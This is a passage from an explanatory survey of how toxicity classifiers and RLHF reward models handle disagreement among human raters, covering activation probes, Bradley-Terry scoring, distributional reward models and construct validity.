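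Random groups can also differ, so the auditor should shuffle the raters between groups and repeat the calculation, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with demographic groups. Even if the result is good, the directions may combine cues such as topic and profanity in a way the model itself never does, because the auditor supplied the group's labels.

### Following the raters' split on each text

In the faithful model, unlike the others, the more raters call a toxic comment hateful, the further it lies along the model's hateful direction. To test for this, the auditor could fit the direction on unanimous comments and then correlate the positions of divided comments with the share of raters who called them hateful. A correlation near the noise ceiling would be the most direct evidence that the overlap in the model corresponds to disagreement among people. A correlation near 0 would count against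 that, unless the direction was too noisy or the model encodes the disagreement elsewhere.

The auditor also has to choose a layer. Trying every layer and reporting the best result would inflate it, so Guo and colleagues chose each network's layer using other people's judgments before testing it on a given participant.

Even a high correlation could arise because both the raters and the model respond to something superficial. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* considers six features of a text that might predict disagreement, including its length, rare words, negation and unclear references. An auditor could measure the same features, compare comments that are alike in them, and check whether the activations still predict how the raters split.

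Yes-or-no labels create another problem, because a comment that half of raters call hateful and a comment that everyone finds mildly hateful might both lie halfway along the direction. Graded ratings like those Zhang and Çöltekin studied can distinguish the two. If a model places both kinds of comment in the same position, it has learned the average rating but not how much raters disagree.

No published study seems to link raters' disagreement on individual texts to a language model's activations. Zhang and Çöltekin predicted the spread of ratings for each post from its text, but did not audit how another model represents the post. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) does examine neurons inside models. It found that a model's toxicity labels agreed better with people's when the prompt mentioned a demographic attribute that activated more specialized neurons. The correlation was 0.74 for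 a Llama model and 0.77 for a Qwen model. But each data point is an attribute, such as the importance of religion, rather than a comment, so the result does not show which comments divide people.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses a distinction in its activations by adding or removing the corresponding direction while the model runs and observing how its answers change. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) first trains probes on seven types of scenario and tests them on an eighth, holding out each type in turn, and then intervenes along the same dimensions. An audit of hatefulness could similarly leave out all comments about religion when finding the direction, then test it on those comments.

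Suppose that adding the hateful direction raises a model's average hate score from 0.40 to 0.70 but its toxicity score only from 0.60 to 0.62. The model then appears to use the two categories separately, even if the cosine between the two directions was high. If the toxicity score instead rises to 0.88, the model may use a shared representation for both answers, or the hateful direction may contain toxicity because of the comments used to compute it, as the necktie direction contained facial hair. Repeating the test with a direction computed from agreed and balanced comments would help to decide between these explanations.

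If neither score changes, the model may not use the direction, or it may have other ways to reach the same answer. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) found that strengthening certain toxic components made a model's output more toxic, while suppressing them had little effect. The paper attributes the small effect to the remaining components, which could still combine to produce toxicity.

A direction can also influence something other than what it is named for. In *From Directions to Cones* (2025), researchers computed a toxicity direction from statements about minority groups and removed it. The model no longer refused outright but still did not write toxic text, which suggests that the direction had more to do with refusal than with toxicity. The researchers concluded that they had not found a valid direction for toxicity.

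These interventions show whether the overlap affects the model's answers. They cannot show that it comes from people, because a model may rely just as heavily on a distinction it has learned badly as on one it has copied accurately. They are therefore most useful after the other tests have narrowed down the cause of the overlap.

### A comparison with labelled Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons between directions inside models and human labels. They studied seven pairs of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version further trained to follow instructions. They started from short scenarios that psychologists had written about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used GPT-5-mini to expand these to about 200 per category, and human experts checked the results.

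Yu and colleagues then measured how far Reddit posts lay along the directions computed from these scenarios. Their claim that the models align with human judgments means that posts people had labelled "care", for example, tended to lie further along the care direction than non-moral posts did. It does not mean that the models reproduced how strongly people felt or how their judgments were split. They also did not compare the results with a noise ceiling.

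The separation was real but modest. In the base models, the typical gap between labelled and non-moral posts was between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. The median probability that a random labelled post lay further along the direction than a random non-moral one ranged from 56 percent for loyalty to 61 percent for authority, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the best base model, this probability averaged 66 percent across foundations. Yu and colleagues took these figures from whichever layer separated the posts most, which somewhat inflates them.

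The choice of posts limits what we can learn about disagreement from the study. Yu and colleagues started with 61,200 posts and kept only those with a single label and high-confidence annotations. This gave them a clearer standard, but it excluded posts that belong to several categories and probably most of those that divide people, both of which an audit of disagreement would need.

The remaining posts are roughly equivalent to an agreed and unmixed subset. Among them, loyalty and authority posts lay only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models, again at the most favorable layer. People had confidently distinguished these posts, so human disagreement is an unlikely explanation for the overlap, and the models may have confused the two foundations.

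The measure may also be flawed, since the loyalty direction barely separated loyalty posts from non-moral ones. The researchers derived that direction from single sentences of about 15 words, and they represented each Reddit post by the activation at its last token. A probe trained to tell loyalty posts from authority posts might do much better.

Instruction training also changed how clearly the models separated the posts, although the human labels stayed the same. It widened the gap for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B but narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the separation in at least one version, before or after instruction training, must therefore differ from what we would expect from the labels alone.

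Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations and gave the models a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, answers about the foundation rose steadily as the researchers added more of its direction, so the directions can influence answers. Testing whether loyalty and authority overlap in use would also require measuring how much the loyalty direction changes answers about authority.

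### Why two studies group the foundations differently

In most of the 14 models, fairness, loyalty and authority lay close together, while care and sanctity each stood apart. Reblitz-Richardson, who trained six probes on smaller models, found that care and sanctity clustered together in 10 of 16 layers. Neither study found the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts. According to research that Yu and colleagues cite, the grouping also varies across human cultures, so there is no fixed human pattern for the models to match.

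The two studies differ in almost every step:

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 to 70 billion parameters, base and instruction-trained | 1 to 7 billion parameters, base only |
| Foundations | Five | Six, including liberty |
| Comparison texts | Breaches of convention | Neutral sentences matched to each moral one |
| Activation used | Last token | Average over all tokens |
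| Direction | Difference of means | Probe weights |
| Closeness | Gap between the scores of human-labelled posts | Cosine between directions |

The last difference may matter most. Two directions can differ substantially even when real posts score similarly on both, perhaps because posts about loyalty often mention leaders and rules. The comparison texts also matter, because disobeying a teacher resembles a breach of convention more than hurting a child does. Subtracting conventional breaches may therefore remove more of what is distinctive about authority than about care.

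The findings also conflict less than they appear to in the summaries. Reblitz-Richardson printed all the cosines for one middle layer. In that layer, loyalty and authority were the closest pair (0.33), and fairness was closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). Yu and colleagues found loyalty and authority close in every model, and fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14. Care and sanctity may have shared a cluster in other layers partly because both were far from the rest. Applying both methods to the same model and posts would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the measurements.

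## What reward models do with disagreement

Blurred categories matter more when developers use a model's scores to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores each response to a prompt, and developers train a chatbot to write responses that score highly. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters often disagree about which is better, and a single score can't record why.

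### The Bradley-Terry formula

Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then:

probability that a rater picks A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores that best fits the raters' choices:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share who pick A ÷ share who pick B)

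Suppose a user asks for a joke about people from Eastbrook. Response A tells one, response B politely declines, and 60 percent of raters pick A. The gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.405. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this kind of model assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences. But very different groups of raters could produce the same 60 percent:

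| Raters | Pick A | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives two answers | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone thinks A is better but slips 40% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer A and the rest pick at random | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

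Ordinary preference data can fill in only the "pick A" and "two raters disagree" columns, which are the same in every row. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell the rows apart. The choices show how many people pick each response, but not whether the split is lasting or how many raters had no preference.

They also prove that the missing information can be recovered by both asking the same raters twice and letting them decline to choose, two remedies already described for ordinary labels. The lasting disagreement is the rate at which raters contradict each other minus the rate at which they contradict themselves. In the table, this is 48 percentage points for the two firm camps and 0 for the raters who all lean slightly.

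Even with both changes, the first two rows of the table look identical, so a weak preference still can't be distinguished from a strong one with frequent mistakes. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the task rather than different values.

Repeated answers from the same rater are also scarce. In the simulations, each comparison had 512 anonymous choices and up to 64 raters who answered twice. By contrast, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

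A "no preference" option could change the results considerably, because people often find several responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts about local questions on which background might affect the answer. Each prompt had three responses, which three of the participants marked acceptable or not. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants.

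That figure is less striking than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if they had accepted the same share at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have met the same standard. The acceptance rate is more informative, and it means that participants accepted about two of the three responses they saw.

### Strength of feeling

The Bradley-Terry score also doesn't reflect how strongly each rater feels. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the others.

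Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose the information lowers each well-off user's satisfaction by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 10. If 80 percent of users are well off, including it raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80 percent of raters pick the response without it, so the reward model scores that response higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

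More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a ranking by average reward across types of users can't be learned without information about the raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes, and shows that under its model of decision-making this is enough to estimate the average preference, though an average doesn't show whether the raters split into opposing groups.

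### What raters disagreed about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreement in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from differences between the scores. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

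These percentages alone are a poor measure of real disagreement, because a pair counts as divergent if even one rater dissents. If four raters all held the same view and each picked the wrong response one time in ten, at least one would dissent on 34 percent of pairs. A stricter count includes only pairs in which raters significantly preferred opposite responses, which made up 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2.

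Zhang and colleagues then read samples of diverging pairs and identified ten causes:

| Cause | What the disagreement concerned | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
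| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model seems unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One response helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

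The columns add up to more than 100 percent because a pair can have several causes. The samples contained at most 150 pairs per dataset, so each figure could be off by several percentage points.

Much of the disagreement was about length, layout and unclear prompts. Disputes about refusals come closer to disputes about harm, but raters in MultiPref were four times as likely to disagree about which of two refusals was better as about whether to refuse at all. If a reward model predicts that a response will divide raters, the most likely reason is that some will find it too long or too short.

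Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than error. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. If a rater misclicks when one response is much longer than the other, the error looks like a disagreement about verbosity. VariErr showed that some raters withdraw their labels when they see them again.

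*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) takes the opposite view and estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, are noise. But raters judged helpfulness in one part of HH-RLHF and harmlessness in the other, so some labels that look wrong by one standard may be correct by the other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters sometimes pick a response without having a preference, so other labels may not express any view.

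### Confident scores on divided pairs

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent how evenly raters split over a pair of responses, but not why they split. A pair that divides raters 60–40 should get a much smaller reward gap than one on which they all agree, but Zhang and colleagues found that this hardly happened in practice.

The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict the raters' average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses were 1.57 points apart on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, and 1.34 points apart on pairs where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The scores were 0.86 points apart even on pairs that most raters considered tied.

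Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to test whether small gaps identify divided pairs. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random divided pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref. Training on every rater's label, which should have helped, gave 0.438. Two much larger published reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400.

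These scores are no better than chance and may be slightly worse. One possible reason is that pairs where every preference was slight didn't count as diverging. The responses in the pairs that did count probably differ in obvious ways, such as length, and a reward model that has learned to favor longer responses will score them far apart.

Reward models that predict a distribution of scores did better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. One version predicted a mean and a spread for each response and learned from the full range of raters' answers, including ties and slight preferences. It raised AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615. Another predicted how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and raised AUROC on HelpSteer2 from 0.489 to 0.648. At predicting raters' preferences, the first version was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models and the second was slightly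 less accurate. An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest, because the model ranks a divided pair below an agreed one about a third of the time.

The language model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref was also decisive when raters disagreed. It picked a winner in 73 percent of the pairs raters agreed on and 76 percent of the pairs that strongly divided them. When raters were split between a response that complied with a potentially harmful request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Developers who rely on such a judge therefore take a side in the dispute, perhaps without knowing it.

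### Four ways to represent disagreement

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the single score:

| Method | What it predicts | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | A distribution of scores for each response | One choice per pair |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Scores from several reward models, whose votes should match the raters' split | Several raters per pair, who can be anonymous |
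| Variance-aware model with anchors | A mean and a spread for each response | Choices between responses, plus two rough quality labels for individual responses |
| Diffusion reward model | A sample of possible scores for each response, which can form several peaks | Ratings of individual responses, or choices between two |

None of these methods uses repeated answers from the same rater, so none can separate rater error from opposed values.

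**Distributional preference learning.** Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's score with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

probability that a rater picks A = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. A large σ brings a response's win rate against every other response closer to 50–50, so the model can learn σ from many comparisons even if each has only one label.

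They tested the method on HH-RLHF without including in the model's input whether each label was about helpfulness or harmlessness. When they trained the model on one kind of label at a time, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 percent for harmlessness. When they trained it on both kinds together, the text explained only 53 percent, and this drop revealed that the input was missing information.

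The extra spread would have appeared even if all the raters had held the same views, because the missing information was which question each rater had answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random mistakes as hidden context, so careless labels widen the spread too.

The spread in predicted scores can be useful even when its cause is unknown. The researchers tested two reward models on prompts that other people had designed to trick chatbots into harmful responses. The standard model preferred the harmful response to a safe one for 25 percent of the prompts. The distributional model preferred the harmful response for 13 percent when it ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1 percent of its predicted scores. The distributional model's accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

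**Pairwise-calibrated ensembles.** Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and weight each one. If 60 percent of raters pick the joke about Eastbrook, the models that score it higher than the alternative should have 60 percent of the total weight. They train the models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones.

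The data don't support the claim that each model in the ensemble represents a group of people. Like soft labels, the shares don't show which raters made which choices, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences would fit the same data. If everyone liked the joke but rejected it by mistake 40 percent of the time, the ensemble would still give 40 percent of its weight to models that reject it.

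On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched raters' splits better than any single model that always picks one winner could. This is easy when raters are closely divided. If a share p of raters choose the majority's response, a model that always picks the winner has a squared error of (1 − p)², while predicting 50–50 gives (p − 0.5)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − p, so predicting 50–50 for every pair has a lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75 percent. An ensemble of two models that always disagree would make exactly that prediction.

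The average majority is 63 percent in MultiPref and 74 percent in HelpSteer2, so meeting the threshold on those datasets doesn't show that the ensemble learned which pairs people disagree on. The result is more convincing for a dataset of Reddit summaries, where the average majority is 84 percent.

**Variance-aware models with anchors.** Another problem with models that predict a mean and a spread is that choices between responses don't determine either quantity. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a 60–40 split fits two responses whose means are 0.36 apart with standard deviations of 1, but also two whose means are 1.07 apart with standard deviations of 3. A spread of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, although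 one response's spread can still be compared with another's.

Their solution is to add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good". Put these at −1 and 1 on the scale, and suppose people rate two responses:

| | At least acceptable | Good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Response B | 63% | 37% | 0 | 3 |

The responses have the same mean, but many more people consider B either good or unacceptable. The two percentages are enough to calculate both the mean and the spread.

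However, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models. They converted a single machine score for each response into the two labels, so the anchors contain no human disagreement. On HelpSteer3, a related dataset, the anchors raised accuracy on a standard test from 79.4 percent for a Bradley-Terry model to as much as 83.8 percent. Part of that gain may come from information in the other model's scores about response quality. To study human disagreement, researchers would need several human ratings of each response, and even then the spread in ratings could come from carelessness.

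A mean and a spread describe scores with a single peak, which fits poorly if half the raters love a response and half hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts diffusion, a technique from image generation. Its model starts with a random number and adjusts it in steps, guided by the text, until it becomes a plausible score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can cluster around several values.

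One version of the reward model, trained on 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 qualities, was tested against the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. Its predictions for helpfulness were closer to the raters' scores than those of a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.80 compared with 1.03. For correctness, it did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others.

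The model also produced several peaks more often when raters disagreed:

| Human ratings of the response | Several peaks for helpfulness | Several peaks for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Some low and some high | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The trend is real, but an output with several peaks is weak evidence that people disagree about that particular response. Raters' helpfulness scores were within one point of each other for about 57 percent of responses, so at the rates in the table, almost half of the outputs with several peaks were for responses on which raters nearly agreed.

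The results for correctness also show that the peaks don't identify opposed values. Whether an answer is correct is mostly a question of fact, so when some raters score it low and others high, some of them have probably missed a mistake or seen one that isn't there. The model produced several peaks for responses that divided raters over correctness about as often as for responses that divided them over helpfulness.

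Wang and colleagues report that MultiPref raters judged harmlessness consistently in 87 percent of examples. Most pairs of responses may contain nothing harmful, so this consistency doesn't necessarily mean that people agree about what is harmful.

### When "harmful" and "offensive" get the same score

Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbor's barking dog. One response calmly explains how to poison the dog, and another gives sensible advice but insults the neighbor's religion. If a reward model gives both the same low score, a chatbot trained on these scores has no incentive to prefer the insult to the poison. But an auditor can't conclude from the scores that the reward model confuses harm with offense, or that people do.

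A reward model that outputs a single score can rate two responses equally low for unrelated reasons. If annotators prefer a polite and helpful answer to each of them 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry training scores each response ln 9, or about 2.2, below that answer. The model's activations may still distinguish the two responses clearly, which the auditor could test with a probe.

The auditor should also compare only responses to the same prompt. Raters never choose between responses to different prompts, so a reward model would fit their choices equally well if it added 5 to the score of every response to one prompt. Equal scores for a harmful response to one prompt and an offensive response to another may therefore be meaningless.

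For the two responses about the dog, equal scores make a prediction that the auditor can check, which is that raters choosing directly between them will split 50–50. Raters may rarely have made this choice in the training data, because both responses would usually appear beside a better one. The auditor could ask a new group of raters to choose, allow them to answer "no preference", and ask again a few weeks later:

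| What the raters do | What the equal scores mean |
|---|---|
| Nearly all prefer the insulting response | The reward model misses a distinction that people make |
| They split evenly and repeat their answers | The scores hide a lasting disagreement, over values or over the question |
| They split evenly and often change their answers | People have weak preferences or make many slips |
| Most choose "no preference" | The scores match people's judgment |

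Only the first result is evidence of model confusion, and the auditor would need to see it for many such pairs. If the raters remain split, the auditor also has to ask them why, since some may have judged how dangerous each response was and others how unpleasant it was to read.

Some reward models have separate outputs for different qualities, and an auditor may find that the outputs for "harmful" and "offensive" rise and fall together. The same problem arises with classifiers, and the auditor can again use balanced texts on which raters agree. The auditor also needs to check the training data. In the collection that Wang and colleagues used, each example has ratings for only some of the 19 qualities. If the ratings for two qualities come from different datasets, there may be no response that the same rater judged for both. In that case, the correlation between the two outputs can't show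 how people relate the two qualities.

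## Whether matching human disagreement is the right standard

Suppose a model gives the Eastbrook comment a 0.6 probability of being hateful, exactly the share of raters who called it hateful. Its developer might argue that people disagree here, the model reproduces their disagreement, and so the model is not at fault. This argument leaves out several premises. It works only if all of these are true:

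1. Competent people disagree about whether the comment is hateful.
2. The model's output matches their disagreement.
3. The raters are the people whose views the model should match.
4. Their disagreement does not come from prejudice or missing information.
5. They are all answering the same question.
6. The model's job is to describe opinion rather than to apply a rule.

Repeated labels and representation audits can test the first two. The rest concern the choice of raters, the meaning of the word and the purpose of the model, so a model could pass every test of how faithfully it reproduces human disagreement and still be unsuitable for its intended use.

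### Whose disagreement the model copies

Suppose a slang phrase seems toxic to 20 percent of the group that uses it and to 60 percent of everyone else. The group makes up 30 percent of a platform's users but only 10 percent of its raters. The shares who call the phrase toxic are then:

raters: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56

users: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48

A model that predicts 0.56 matches its raters exactly but overestimates the share of users who find the phrase toxic, which is less than half.

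Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from survey research, such as recruiting by quota and giving more weight to labels from groups with too few annotators. Outsiders can rarely check whether developers do this. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022.

Someone also has to choose which population a representative sample should represent. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists. The platform's users as a whole might have split quite differently over the same messages. The choice of population matters more for some content than for others. In an eight-country study that the paper cites, people's views of sexually explicit language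 differed strongly by country, but people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful.

### When a faithful copy reproduces prejudice

The best-known example of models learning a bias from toxicity labels is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues used the words of each tweet in two collections to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other, which came from Founta and colleagues.

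They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3 percent of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. For the label "abusive" in the Founta tweets, the corresponding figures were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

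These false alarms contradict the raters' own labels, so a model that matched every label would make none of them. But it would still flag tweets in African American English more often than others, because the raters did.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that the raters were prejudiced. The first collection contains tweets found by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets in African American English may have contained unusually many slurs. Sap and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which they asked new workers, about three-quarters of them white, to judge 1,351 tweets. Workers given no extra information answered 42.5 percent of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1 percent among workers told the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1 percent among those asked to consider the author's likely race.

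The tweets were the same in each case, so some of the original labels probably reflected workers not knowing who was speaking. Some workers may also have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, a model that perfectly matched the original labels would have copied judgments that a sentence of context could change.

A model can also learn a prejudice that no rater expressed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes how words for identities become false signals of toxicity when they appear disproportionately in abusive training examples. If most training comments that contain the word "Muslim" are abusive, a model may treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, even if raters labelled every comment correctly.

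Tracing a model's errors to its labels doesn't justify using the model, because a person whose harmless post is removed is harmed just as much when the error began with the raters. The fault may still lie in the labels and not the model, and if so, the developer should collect better labels before changing anything else.

### Describing opinions or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own opinions, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. If the rule for hate speech includes attacks on people's home towns, the four raters who answered "no" for the Eastbrook comment made a mistake, but they may not have if the researchers asked for their own opinions.

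To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as alpha does.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
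| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement, but the short definition removed none. Raters with the short definition disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave personal opinions. In datasets such as Founta's, whose raters saw a brief definition of each label, the labels may look like applications of a rule when they are mostly opinions. If a platform trains a model on such labels to enforce its policy, it can't use the raters' disagreement to defend the model's middling scores, because the raters never saw the policy.

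The best argument for a written rule is that moderators have to treat identical comments alike, and that people can read a rule and object to it. But whoever chooses the rule may leave the people it affects most out of the decision. A rule also can't cover every case. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's moderator guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages, and that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. High agreement shows that raters can follow the guidelines, even if the guidelines are bad.

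*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which rule they used, so nobody can later tell whether two raters who disagreed about a comment read it differently or applied different rules. The paper proposes storing the relevant guidelines alongside each label, which would make the rules easier to check.

### Preserving disagreement for its own sake

Perspectivists object to losing minority views, whatever the effect on accuracy. In the strongest version of this case, Xu and colleagues regard variation in labels as an expression of the plurality of human values, so they would keep it even if a model trained on majority votes scored just as well. Keeping individual labels also has a practical advantage, because developers can work out the majority from them but can't recover them from the majority alone.

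One objection is that many decisions need a single answer, since a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. Xu and colleagues accept this and compare such decisions to those of a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. A moderation system could likewise remove the Eastbrook comment and record that 40 percent of raters did not consider it hateful.

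This is a good answer for records and explanations, but it also means that the decision itself should not copy the split. Pluralism fidelity, a measure that Xu and colleagues suggest for future work, compares the distribution of a model's outputs with the distribution of people's answers. If developers applied it to removals and 60 percent of people favored removing a comment, a model would score best by removing identical comments 60 percent of the time. The model would predict opinion well but moderate arbitrarily. A second suggested measure, minority regret, is more suitable for decisions because it measures how much worse a minority fares than it would under a model designed for that minority.

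Prejudice is a harder problem for this position. Xu and colleagues define human label variation as *legitimate* disagreement, which excludes careless errors but leaves open whether a racist rater's sincere label is legitimate. They also want the raters to reflect the diversity of the target population, and a representative sample will include that population's prejudices. A developer can keep prejudiced labels in a dataset and decline to act on them, but then human disagreement is no longer the standard for the model's decisions.

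### Which concept the labels measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, begin by asking what the labels are supposed to measure. Toxicity and fairness are constructs, abstract properties that nobody can observe directly. A label measures a construct only under certain assumptions, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports those assumptions.

One of their examples shows why reproducing labels accurately is not enough. Some American health systems used models to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the models predicted future medical costs as a substitute for need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. Only 18 percent of the patients selected by one model that researchers analyzed were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this problem, because cost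 was the wrong thing to predict. Similarly, a model that matches toxicity labels perfectly will reproduce any difference between those labels and actual toxicity.

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. Discriminant validity, the most relevant to blurred categories, requires that measures of two constructs correlate only as much as the constructs themselves are related. An auditor therefore needs an account of how closely "toxic" and "hateful" should be related before calling their overlap excessive, and cannot get that account from a model's activations.

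Another aspect, convergent validity, requires a measure to agree with established measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can give false confidence if nobody has validated the established measures. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe how Perspective API became a standard for judging toxicity in language models despite its known biases, and remained one as its shutdown approached. A new model may agree with Perspective only because both learned from similar labels. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

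Perspectivists might reply that defining the concept first only hides the disagreement in the definition. But Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which definition they have chosen, so that others can openly dispute the choice as a matter of values. They don't claim that measurement can settle which definition is right.

### Two clear ideas behind one word

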